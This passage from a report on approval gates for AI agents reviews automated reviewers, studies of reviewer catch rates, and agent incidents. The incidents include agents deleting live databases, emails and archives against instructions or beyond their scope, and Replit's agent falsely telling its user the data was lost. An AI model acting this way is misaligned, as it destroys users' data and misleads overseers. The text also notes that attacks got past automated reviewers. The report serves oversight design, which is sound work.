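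Most of the original misses were not the reviewers' fault. A person who saw only the same request could not have known the rule either, although an experienced colleague might have guessed it. The improvement is a best case, because Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from the answer key, whereas a real company's instructions would leave things out.

The sentence stating the scope also changed what the agents did. In a rerun of all the tasks with the scope stated, none of the three agents proposed any overreach in 384 runs. For these tasks, stating the scope did more than the reviewer could have done, because it prevented the proposals the reviewer was meant to catch.

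Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, found a similar benefit from clearer rules. Beno develops approval software, so the result favours the product, but the test covered 23 models from many vendors. Each model judged made-up tool calls against rules such as "permanently deletes data". One-sentence definitions left too much open, and adding examples of what each rule did and didn't cover raised every model's catch rate. For one model, Jev 1.14, the catch rate rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, while the share of harmless actions interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%.

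Beno's models checked each action against 23 rules, so a small error rate for each rule can add up to frequent interruptions. If each rule wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, independently of the others, about 21% of harmless actions are flagged at least once. A company that adds a rule after every incident could end up with a reviewer that people want to turn off.

Even a clear boundary doesn't help if the reviewer can't see what an action will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for clearing out build files. A file in each project defines what the command removes, so it can delete only the build files in one project and the source code in another. The researchers tested auto mode on 102 tasks with damage hidden in a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. The damage happened in 62.7% of the tasks. When they instead ran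 each command in a sealed copy of the project and showed the reviewer the results, it happened in 6.9%. Both tests used an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so they compare the two designs but don't measure Anthropic's own classifier. The method also works only for actions that the company can undo, which rules out sending a payment.

### Who sets the boundary

Someone still has to set the boundary that the classifier enforces. By default, auto mode trusts the project folder and the servers linked to it, and treats everything else as outside the boundary. A company has to add any other services it trusts and write down any limits that the default rules don't cover.

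For the invoice agent, "pay this week's invoices" is as vague as "delete the old files". A usable scope might limit the agent to paying invoices that match a purchase order from this office, to the account already on file, up to $2,000 each. Once the company has written this down, ordinary payment software can enforce the account and the amount exactly, without a model. A model is more useful for checks that are hard to write as fixed rules, such as whether "consulting services, phase 2" is what the company ordered.

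A mistake in the written scope can also affect thousands of payments. If the manager forgets to exclude suppliers under investigation, the reviewer will consistently approve their invoices. The company therefore needs to check the scope as carefully as it would a promotion.

### The dispute over replacing the person

Supporters compare the classifier with human approval as it works in practice. Some developers turn off approval prompts or write broad allow-rules, and Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had a rule allowing every command beginning with "python". An automated reviewer that misses one dangerous command in nine is far better than no review or the testers, whose catch rate was 13.6%. Simon Willison, an independent developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but he still wants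 outside confirmation of Anthropic's results and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

An automated reviewer is also much easier to test than a clerk. Yang and colleagues could show the same actions to the same model under several conditions, which wouldn't work with a clerk who remembered the first round. A company could replay a thousand old payments overnight, with frauds planted among them, and measure the catch rate and the false refusal rate. It would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model. Anthropic's classifier, for example, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default.

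Critics can point out that an automated reviewer can be inconsistent even though it doesn't tire. When Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's classifier judge the same 24 cases of overreach three times, it missed 13, then 10, then 16. Its mistakes can also spread further than a clerk's. Garner Health, another Anthropic customer, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, so a weakness in the classifier could affect all of their agents at once. Deliberate attacks have got past both Anthropic's and OpenAI's reviewers in testing, and OpenAI does not expect a system of this kind to offer firm guarantees.

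Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it says the classifier should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many careful reviewers there are. A company can test its own staff with planted frauds. If its clerks catch 95%, replacing them with a classifier that catches 89% would make payments less safe, but if they catch 14%, keeping them as the only check is hard to defend.

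Accountability is harder to settle by testing. The company can ask a clerk to explain an approval, and can retrain or discipline the clerk afterwards. A classifier can't be held responsible for its decision, and for most blocks Claude Code returns only the name of the matching rule. But removing the clerk also removes the scapegoat Ben Green warned about, which makes it easier to see that the important decisions were to switch on the reviewer and to define what it should allow. That helps only if the company records who made those decisions. If the agent started in auto mode because of a software update, there may be no one to ask about why the reviewer was switched on.

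## Which gate failed when agents caused damage

After an agent destroys data, people tend to argue about whether to blame the AI or its user. A company deciding what to change also needs to know which gate should have stopped the action.

Five cases have accounts detailed enough to compare. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a business community's live database. That December, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had a disputed role in a disruption at AWS. In February 2026, the open-source assistant OpenClaw deleted more than 200 of a safety researcher's emails, and Claude Code destroyed the servers of an online course provider. In July 2026, Claude Code deleted part of a heritage archive in India.

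| Case | What the agent was meant to do | What its access allowed | Was anyone asked? | What that person could see | Could the damage be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Propose changes and wait | Deleting live data | No | Nothing beforehand | Yes, with a rollback |
| Kiro | Ask before acting, by default | More than Amazon intended | No second person | Amazon doesn't say | Yes, the service came back |
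| OpenClaw | Suggest deletions and wait | Deleting email | No | Deletions already under way | Easily for archived emails, less surely for deleted ones |
| Course provider | Delete only duplicates | Deleting every server | Yes, informally | The command, but not what it would delete | Yes, after 24 hours |
| Heritage archive | Clear a cache | Deleting files across the computer | Unclear | At best, a command with a subtle error | No |

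### Limits that existed only as instructions

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. He had ordered a freeze on all changes and, by SaaStr's count, warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent also had an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025). The agent still deleted the records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

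The eleven warnings did not change what the agent could access. Heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit used one database for previews, testing and the live app at the time. Lemkin had never imagined that they shared a database, and he found no way to enforce a freeze on Replit.

The agent then told Lemkin that the data was permanently lost, but he recovered it. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have lost the data.

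Replit has since given each published app its own live database. But according to Replit's documentation, publishing an app also applies to the live database any changes the agent made to the structure of the development database, including deleted tables. The decision to publish is therefore now a gate. Someone publishing a new page layout could also delete a table of customer data if they don't notice that the agent deleted it in development.

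The deleted emails belonged to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yue had asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", and this had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, according to TechBriefly (2026). On Yue's much larger real inbox, OpenClaw started deleting emails without waiting. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the failure happened during "compaction", when the software shortens a long conversation, so the instruction to wait had probably been lost.

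Connecting the agent to the real inbox was in effect a promotion. Its instructions stayed the same, but its mistakes could now destroy emails that mattered. If the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, the agent could have behaved well there for years without reaching the step that failed.

Yue's attempt to withdraw the agent's permission also failed. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of Yue messaging the agent to stop. The messages had no effect, so Yue had to run to the computer the agent was working on. A "stop" message is just another instruction, and the agent can miss it as it missed the first one.

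### A missing second approval at Amazon

Amazon disputes much of the reporting on the Kiro case. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) summarises a press account that Kiro decided during troubleshooting to "delete and recreate" part of a live environment, which disrupted AWS's cost-analysis systems for about 13 hours. Amazon describes a brief interruption to one service in one of its 39 regions. It blames "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

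Amazon also calls the Financial Times' claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". Amazon made a narrower claim in the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. The company said that a second incident had no impact on a "customer facing AWS service", which does not rule out an impact on an internal service.

The two accounts agree more closely on which gates failed. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". According to The Decoder, the newspaper reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operators, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require. Amazon has since required peer review for production access.

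The misconfigured role explains why the agent could delete the environment, but not why it chose to. Amazon's statement doesn't mention what Kiro did or whether the engineer approved it. An AWS spokesperson said in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that users configure which actions it can take. Even if Kiro did ask, the engineer using it would have answered, while the normal rule requires review by someone else.

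A role with too much access is a failed technical limit whether the cause was "user error" or AI, so the distinction matters little to a company choosing its own gates.

### An approval based on the wrong list

*How I Dropped Our Production Database* is Alexey Grigorev's first-hand account of the third kind of failure. Grigorev runs the course provider DataTalks.Club and managed its servers with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform lists everything it manages in a "state file", and its "destroy" command deletes everything on that list.

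Grigorev was adding a second website to the same setup, against Claude Code's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had changed laptops and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform found no record of the existing infrastructure and started to build everything again. He recalls in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that the plan listed a hundred items instead of five or six. He had switched off permission checks, so the agent was already carrying out the plan when he noticed the number.

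Grigorev stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates, leave production alone and show him the list first. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file across. The agent unpacked it into the working folder, which replaced the list of duplicates with a list of the real servers. The agent then said it would run "terraform destroy", since that would be simpler than deleting items one by one. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it go ahead.

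This is the only one of the five cases in which a person is known to have considered the harmful action and agreed to it. Grigorev teaches Terraform, so he understood the command, but he did not know that the list the command worked from had changed. Terraform normally prints what it is about to delete, which here would have included the live database, and waits for confirmation. Grigorev's timeline describes an "auto-approve" command, which skips that step.

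Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake started the chain of events but produced only duplicates. Production was intact until the agent swapped the list and Grigorev accepted its plan.

The deletion also removed the automated backups, which Grigorev had expected to survive. AWS found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Afterwards, he limited the agent to helping prepare plans, and he reviewed the plans and ran the commands himself.

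### When the stop command needs approval too

The heritage archive is the best-documented case from the second half of 2026, although the account is second-hand. The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* draws on a public report about Claude Code by Udaya Kumar P L, who directs a project at the Mythic Society in Bengaluru to document ancient inscriptions. Udaya was using the agent for routine maintenance, including clearing an application's cache.

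The agent wrote a command to empty certain folders but used double quotation marks where it needed single ones, so the computer replaced the folder's name with nothing before the deletion began. This turned the command into one that deleted everything, starting from the top of the disk. The command ran inside a Linux system that could also reach the computer's Windows drives, so the deletion spread to them.

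The agent tried to stop the process, but a safety classifier twice blocked the attempt as interference with running work. Udaya shut the system down by hand after about four minutes. The society lost roughly 15% of its archive, including the only photographs of some sites. Recovery software found the files' names but none of their contents.

The blog does not establish whether anyone approved the original command. The classifier's involvement suggests that auto mode was on, in which case a person would not normally have seen the command. The blog's claim that elevated privileges caused the spread is doubtful, because the command as printed ran under the web server's ordinary account. That account could probably still delete files on the Windows drives, since this kind of Linux system usually lets every account write to them.

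The failed stop is a reason to let an agent stop without the approval its other actions may need. If the invoice agent needed the clerk's approval to cancel a payment run as well as to start one, it could keep sending bad payments while the clerk was at lunch.

People also have very little time to intervene. Halamish and Tokarev recount that in April 2026 an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds. Yan's participants took about that long to answer a single prompt. Another agent, while rebuilding a test environment, mistook links to other folders for ordinary folders and deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*.

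### Which failures a careful reviewer could have prevented

In most of these cases, no working approval step is known to have been in place, so they are weak evidence that human approval doesn't work. The cases fall into groups that need different repairs.

In the Replit and OpenClaw cases, the limit existed only as an instruction. An approval prompt that the agent couldn't bypass would probably have helped. Lemkin wanted no changes at all and Yue had asked to see the suggestions first, so both would have had good reason to refuse. They might still have approved, since most of Anthropic's testers approved planted commands that were meant to be obviously dangerous, but Lemkin and Yue had far more to lose than those testers did.

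At Amazon, the change skipped the usual review by a second person. A reviewer might have asked why the agent needed to delete a live environment to fix a fault, or might have trusted the engineer and approved the change, so the incident doesn't show that a review would have prevented the deletion.

Grigorev reviewed the action but misunderstood what it would do. Turning his prompts back on might not have saved the database if they had shown only "terraform destroy", because he had already found the agent's reasons convincing. He needed to see the list of items to be deleted. The mistake in the archive case would have been even harder to catch, because someone approving that command would have had to notice the wrong kind of quotation mark.

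None of the five cases is clearly rubber-stamping, where a person has the right information on the screen and approves without reading it. That is the failure that more attentive reviewers could prevent. Grigorev's case comes closest, since he accepts the blame and says he relied too much on the agent. He had also seen an earlier warning sign, the hundred unexpected items.

Suppose the invoice agent sends $50,000 to a fraudster. The repair depends on how the payment got through:

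| What happened | What the company needs to fix |
|---|---|
| The agent's prompt said to ask about new suppliers, but the payment software didn't require it | The payment software |
| The agent used a manager's login, which skips the clerk | The login |
| The clerk approved a screen that showed only the supplier's name | The screen |
| The clerk saw the changed account number and approved anyway | How the clerk reviews payments |

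Retraining the clerk would help only in the last case, but a company that writes "human error" in each incident report would probably retrain the clerk every time.

### What 290 reports add

A much larger collection of cases shows a similar pattern. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing file access between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a flaw without showing any damage.

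The researchers looked for causes in the model, the software around it and the user's review. They found that user review was a contributing cause in 105 of the reports, or 36%. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompts gave the user too little information. Those counts add up to 111, so six reports had both problems.

The same reports also include failures of instructions and technical limits:

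| What failed | Reports |
|---|---|
| The agent did not follow an instruction | 56 |
| The agent could get around a limit on its file tools by typing a command | 77 |
| A filter checked a command's wording and missed its effect | 52 |
| The user had let actions run without prompts | 80 |
| The prompt did not show what the action would do | 31 |

One report can appear in several rows. Of the 56 failures to follow instructions, 28 involved the software dropping the instruction from a long conversation, as probably happened to Yue. A better model alone would not solve that, because the instruction is no longer in the model's input.

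The study has no category for a clear prompt that someone approved carelessly, so it can't show how common that is. In the 80 auto-approved reports, the problem was usually that the user had opened the gate in advance. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to fatigue from hundreds of prompts per session. That is plausible, but they worked from written reports and did not measure users' fatigue.

Users can learn very little from some permission prompts. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file outside the project, and the prompt displayed a long script instead of the simple change it would make. The user approved it and chose not to be asked again about that type of editing command. Another prompt was for permission to run a file called "setup.py", whose name revealed nothing about the code inside.

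Permission creep can also happen in a single step, when a temporary permission lasts too long. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicates. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks with a known outcome, 40% caused damage that nobody could fully undo, 29% took substantial work to repair, and 31% were easy to reverse. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. A company that relies on its agent to report mistakes would therefore miss many of them, although most users in the study noticed the harm immediately.

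### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports record harmful actions that got through, and rarely the ones that a gate stopped. For any gate,

number of reports = harmful actions attempted × share the gate misses × share of the damage that someone reports

Suppose agents attempt 1,000 harmful actions in sessions without permission prompts and 5,000 in sessions with them, because more people keep the prompts on. Reviewers refuse 60% of the 5,000, so 2,000 get through. If people report 1% of the damage, sessions without prompts will produce 10 reports and sessions with prompts will produce 20. The prompts would look twice as bad as no prompts, even though reviewers stopped most of the harmful actions they were asked to approve.

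The same problem applies to the 80 auto-approved reports, whose share of the study's total can't settle how dangerous bypass mode is. They make up 28% of the reports, close to the 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions that began in bypass mode. That similarity doesn't establish that turning off prompts adds little risk, because the study covers 13 products over two years, many reports may not mention the setting, and people may turn off prompts mainly for safer work.

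The results also depend on where the reports came from. Of the 290 reports, 205 came from GitHub, where programmers discuss software faults. An accounts department that loses $1,900 to an altered invoice is unlikely to post about it there. Zhong and colleagues also excluded cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. This makes sense for studying misuse by agents, but it removes some human mistakes.

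Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the security company Cyera, searched more broadly. In 7,246 public records, they found 188 incidents in which AI systems harmed organizations without an outside attacker. They say that the 65 deletion cases came overwhelmingly from coding agents working without confirmation gates, which fits the other evidence. Their figures are rough, because the three categories they describe add up to 218 cases rather than 188. Cyera also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells products to protect data. They found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from that December, but we can't tell whether each agent became more dangerous without knowing how many were in use. They believe that they saw only a fraction of the failures, because many companies don't disclose them.

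Some reports may blame the wrong program. One developer who accused Claude Code of repeatedly erasing uncommitted work later traced the problem to a tool they had built. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user describes a friend's documents disappearing on the day the friend first used Codex, even though full access was off. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove that Codex deleted them.

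Udaya has called for a register of agent incidents, like the registers in aviation and medicine. It would also need to include the harmful actions that gates stopped, to show how well gates work. Companies could take these from their own logs. The register might still miss careless approvals, because someone who clicked yes on a clear warning has little reason to report it and may not remember doing so.

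## How to make approval harder to rubber-stamp and permission easier to withdraw

A company can add a missing technical limit by changing software, but getting a clerk to check a payment carefully is harder. Researchers have tested several ways to do this, though rarely on people approving a real agent's actions at work.

### Ask about fewer and larger decisions

Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests for single permissions. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that users scrutinize plans more. If so, a company could get better review for less effort by replacing hundreds of prompts with a few plans. This would fit the argument in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that a reviewer has a limited amount of attention to allocate.

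We can't settle this from the two figures, because people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to harm. A developer may want a different method, or notice that the agent misunderstood the request. Suppose one plan in 100 contains a harmful step. If users caught every one, that would explain only one of the 39 percentage points, and the other 38 would be disagreements about how to do the job. Rejecting a plan also causes less delay than refusing a command halfway through a task, because the agent can write another plan before it starts work.

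The 39% is still decent evidence that many users read plans, because it is hard to object to a plan without reading at least part of it. But they might not notice one bad step in a plan that otherwise looks sensible. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands tested only single prompts, so it doesn't show whether they would. A clerk could reject the invoice agent's payment list because it pays one supplier too early, and still miss an altered account number on line 43.

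In a long task, the company also has to decide when to ask for approval. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) compared a single check at the end with several along the way in *When Should Users Check?*. Their 48 participants had to find and repair the mistakes of a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. The researchers placed the checks using a formula that weighs the time each check takes against the time people lose when they discover a mistake late and have to redo every step after it.

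The extra checks cut the average time per task from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Each check took 38% less time because people had to look at only the latest steps. The checks reduced the time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when it went wrong late.

Zhou and colleagues measured time, not how many harmful actions people stopped. Six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake, so people had good reason to look for one. Their formula also assumes that someone can redo a bad step, which is possible with a shopping basket but not with a bank transfer. For the invoice agent, the study supports checking which invoices match which purchase orders before the agent prepares 60 payments from them. The company would need another check just before the money leaves, even where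 following the formula would mean skipping it to save time.

### Show what the action will do

Fewer prompts give the clerk more time for each one, but that helps only if the screen shows what the clerk needs to know. Hossain and colleagues, whose consequence screen raised the catch rate in the fifth section, tested four screens in all:

| What the screen shows | Harmful requests refused | Acceptable requests refused | Median time per decision |
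|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the request as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a log of every step as well | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

In the auditor example, the last screen showed the user's restriction, "summary totals only", at the top. Just above the buttons, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. This was not labeled a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare the attachment with the restriction. The reviewer could also open the log entries that supported the statement about the attachment.

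Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts. Rearranging them added about 8 points, but the adjusted estimate ranges from 20 points better to 4 points worse. With either of the last two screens, people approved 7 of the 30 harmful requests that depended on a chain of several steps, possibly because one sentence is too short to explain such a chain.

If the invoice clerk behaved like these volunteers, reviewing 1,000 payments on the last screen instead of the first would stop about three more of the ten harmful ones, saving roughly $6,200. Each review would take twice as long, adding about $2,000 in costs, and the clerk would wrongly refuse 58 more payments, costing about $1,200. The company would save roughly $3,000 overall. But half of the volunteers' requests were malicious, and a clerk who sees one bad payment in a hundred would probably benefit less from the better screen.

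The statement on the screen also has to be right. It came from a monitor that tracks which files the agent made from which other files, and in a separate test the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. Hossain and colleagues have not tested what reviewers do when the summary is wrong, and they warn that people may trust it too much. When the monitor blocked actions by itself, one agent carried out harmful actions in 5.0% of runs instead of 43.3%, and completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks instead of 104. So when software can check a fact, such as whether an account number matches the one on file, it is probably better to block a payment that fails the check than to display the result and rely on the clerk to read it.

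Salerno and colleagues also recommend that prompts show whether an action is reversible, and that users be able to refuse either a single action or the whole approach behind it. If the clerk turns down an invoice because the supplier is under investigation, a button that refuses only that payment leaves the agent free to propose paying the supplier's next invoice.

### Make the reviewer decide first

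Another remedy is to make people form their own judgment before they can accept the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar but had fewer. A simulated AI offered suggestions and misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. The others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

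When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it right away, compared with 48% under the three stricter designs. Correct choices rose from 8% to 27%. But people who did the same meals without any AI were right 49% of the time, so the stricter designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad suggestions. For the full answer, which included choosing a replacement, the share who followed the AI fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance.

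People found the stricter designs more complex and liked them only slightly less, rating them 3.62 out of 5 on average against 3.78. But those who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong, so a company that lets its staff vote on approval screens may end up with the one that catches the fewest AI errors. The experiment also took only about 15 minutes, too short to show whether people would learn to get through the extra step without thinking.

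Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three designs of this kind failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgments about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, and planted errors in three of them. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about what the plan assumed, another answered questions about what would happen if a step were different, and a third answered both kinds. A control group answered neither.

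People who considered the plan's assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, significantly fewer than the "what if" group but not significantly fewer than the control group. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the questions about assumptions, but when they adjusted for differences between people and tasks, those questions were associated with less accurate feedback than no questions. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful. Relying on a questionnaire to make up for a weak approval step would be risky.

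The extra step for the invoice clerk should produce evidence that software can't. Retyping an account number is pointless because the payment software can compare the digits. When a supplier's bank details change, the company could keep the "approve" button locked until the clerk has called the supplier on the phone number already on file and entered the name of the person who confirmed the change. A hurried clerk could invent a name, but the company can check a few entries against its phone records.

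### Test the reviewer with planted cases

With any of these designs, the organization still needs to measure what the clerk catches. Airports routinely do this with their screeners, using a method called threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener learns right afterward that it was a test.

*Aviation Security*, a US Government Accountability Office report, describes how the country's airport security agency uses the results. Managers review each screener's score every month and send anyone below a target for retraining. About 6,500 times a year, the agency also sends people through checkpoints with prohibited items, because a good score on X-ray images doesn't show that the rest of the procedure works.

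Planted cases can also make people better at finding real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports an experiment in which 32 people found 75.6% of rare targets with planted ones mixed in, against 68.0% without them, and false alarms didn't rise significantly. Planting seems to work by making targets feel more common. But when people searched for two kinds of target and the researchers planted only one, they got no better at finding the other. A clerk who meets only planted account changes may therefore get no better at spotting duplicate invoices. The effect may also be smaller in an office. A quarter of the images in the 32-person experiment were planted, while three planted frauds a week among 60 payments would raise the share of bad payments only from 1% to about 6%.

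Planted cases must look real, or they will measure how well reviewers spot fakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from a European airport. After correcting for how they had chosen the images, they found that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners at that airport caught 88% of planted images on average, and some of that success may come from recognising fakes. Suppose a clerk reviews 30 planted payments and catches all ten that look fake but only four of the 20 realistic ones. The measured catch rate is 47%, but the rate for realistic fraud is 20%.

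Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. If a clerk catches 4 of 30 realistic cases, the estimated catch rate is 13%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 31%. If a clerk catches 18, the estimate is 60%, with an interval of about 41% to 77%. Thirty cases are enough to tell a poor reviewer from a fairly good one, but not to tell whether a change to the screen raised the rate from 13% to 20%. The company must also keep the results. GAO found that individual airports had not sent all of their test results to the national database, which limited the agency's use of them for training.

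AWS also plants test cases, but they check whether the agent calls the expected tools in the expected order. No approver has to judge the cases, so a perfect result is no evidence that the clerk would refuse a bad payment. In November 2026, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* found the same gap at AI developers. Apollo Research had planted failures to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated reviewers, but nobody had published a comparable test of the people who review what the companies' monitors flag.

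An invoice company could close this gap by sending planted payments to the clerk's normal queue. The payment software would need to recognise and discard them even if the clerk clicked "approve", because otherwise the test could lose real money.

### Add a second approver

Two people who check independently should catch more than one. If each has a catch rate of *c*, the chance that at least one of them refuses a harmful payment is

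1 − (1 − *c*)²

Two reviewers who each catch 59.6% would together catch 83.7%, and two who each catch 13.6% would catch 25.4%.

It is difficult to keep two approvers independent. When two people must sign, each may assume the other has checked. If that cut each clerk's catch rate from 59.6% to below about 36%, the pair would catch less than one clerk who felt solely responsible. Two people can also miss the same problem, for example when the screen hides the account number from both. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that studies disagree on whether a second searcher helps people find rare targets, and that the cost of adding one may be prohibitive.

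A company can lower these risks by giving the two people different jobs. One could confirm that the goods arrived while the other confirms the bank account, and neither would see the other's answer until both had decided. The company could also plant faulty requests to test whether each person still catches them.

The second check is worth its cost only on large payments. Suppose one payment in 2,000 is fraudulent, and a second reviewer raises the catch rate from 59.6% to 83.7%. The extra review takes $2 of work and saves an average of about $6 on a $50,000 invoice, but only 24 cents on a $2,000 invoice.

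### Let permission lapse, shrink and stop

Some bad payments will get past all these checks, so the company also has to be able to take permission back. Wang and colleagues observe that "always allow" clicks only widen what an agent may do. They found no product with a principled way to narrow it again.

An expiry date is the simplest remedy. A permission with an expiry date ends if the manager does nothing, whereas under an access review it continues. The permission can lapse at a bad time, such as when the manager is on holiday. To keep payments going, the company can have an expired permission revert to the clerk's approval. Renewal can become another rubber stamp, so whoever renews should at least see how the agent used the permission. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the approvals may reflect fatigue. By that reasoning,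 software shouldn't renew a permission merely because the clerk kept clicking "yes".

Automatic demotion can happen at any time. When an agent's safety score falls too low, AWS's design narrows the agent's permissions, reinstalls the last version that passed every test, and alerts the operators. But a clerk who approves everything helps keep that score high, so a supplier's complaint or a mismatch in the bank statement would be a safer trigger for demoting the invoice agent.

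The trigger can be sensitive because a false alarm costs little. Sending a week's 60 payments back to the clerk costs $120 in review time, which is worthwhile if there is more than a 6% chance that the clerk will stop a $2,000 loss that week.

An emergency stop removes everything at once. In AWS's design, an operator activates a single rule that forbids every tool call through the gateway.

Stopping an agent may not stop work it has already handed to another program. Suppose the invoice agent gave ten payments to a helper program a minute before its permission was withdrawn. The helper isn't notified of the withdrawal, so it keeps sending the payments. Jarmak describes a solution in which the payment service checks each request. Each grant of authority carries a number, and withdrawing the grant raises the number that the service accepts. The helper's requests still carry the old number,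 so the service refuses them.

### Why stopping an agent does not reverse what it did

A stop prevents the next action. What the company can do about earlier ones depends on what they were:

| What the agent did before the stop | What the company can do |
|---|---|
| Changed a supplier's bank details | Restore the earlier record |
| Scheduled a payment for tomorrow | Cancel it |
| Sent a payment | Ask the bank and the recipient to return it |
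| Emailed invoice data to an outsider | Ask the outsider to delete it |

AWS's design makes the first repair possible by recording the state of the system before each action. The company has to keep that record where the agent can't change or delete it. Jarmak makes the same point about backups, which are useless if the failure that destroys the data can destroy them too.

A stop can also leave a job half done. If 35 of the 60 payments had gone out, restarting the run might pay those 35 again. To prevent this, Jarmak recommends saving an identifier for each operation before sending it and reusing that identifier in any retry. A bank that recognises the identifier can report the earlier payment instead of making a second one. If the bank doesn't support this, someone has to compare the payment list with the bank statement before restarting.

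The most useful way to make payments reversible is to delay them. If the company holds every payment for one working day, it can still cancel the payment during that time. It might lose a few early-payment discounts. The delay also helps only if something can raise an alarm that day, such as an automatic message telling the supplier which account will receive the money.

### The invoice agent, redesigned

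Assume that 25 of the company's 60 weekly payments are for $200 or less, 31 are between $200 and $10,000, and four are larger. The original fourth stage let the agent pay anything under $2,000 alone. A safer version might look like this:

| Gate | Rule |
|---|---|
| Technical limit | The payment software accepts only invoices that match a purchase order and accounts already on file. Without approval, the agent can pay up to $200 per invoice and $1,000 a day in total. It can't edit supplier records. Every payment waits one working day. |
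| Per-action approval | The clerk approves payments between $200 and $10,000 on a screen that shows the order, the account and where each detail came from. Two people with different checks approve anything larger. A changed bank account requires a phone call to the supplier. |
| Promotion | A manager, not the clerk, decides. The $200 limit requires 299 payments in a row that passed an independent check, and a $500 limit requires about 750. |
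| Withdrawal | Permission to pay alone lapses after 90 days. A confirmed bad payment or a new model sends every payment back to the clerk. Anyone in the accounts department can stop the agent and cancel payments that are still waiting. |

The daily limit matters most if an attacker takes over the agent. The original cap limited each payment but not the day's total. Under the new limits, the organization can lose at most $5,000 to unapproved payments in a working week, even if nobody notices. The daily limit should rarely block genuine work, because the agent makes only about five small payments a day.

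The clerk now reviews 31 payments a week plus three planted ones. This takes about 19 minutes at the 33 seconds per review that Hossain and colleagues measured for their last screen. After ten weeks, the company has 30 test results. Suppose it decided beforehand to count the clerk's approval as a checkpoint only if the catch rate is very likely above 60%. The clerk would have to catch at least 24 of the 30, because 24 catches give an interval of about 61% to 92%. A clerk who caught 15 would need more testing. If the clerk caught only four, the company would stop treating the approval as a safeguard and find out whether the screen or the clerk's attention was at fault.

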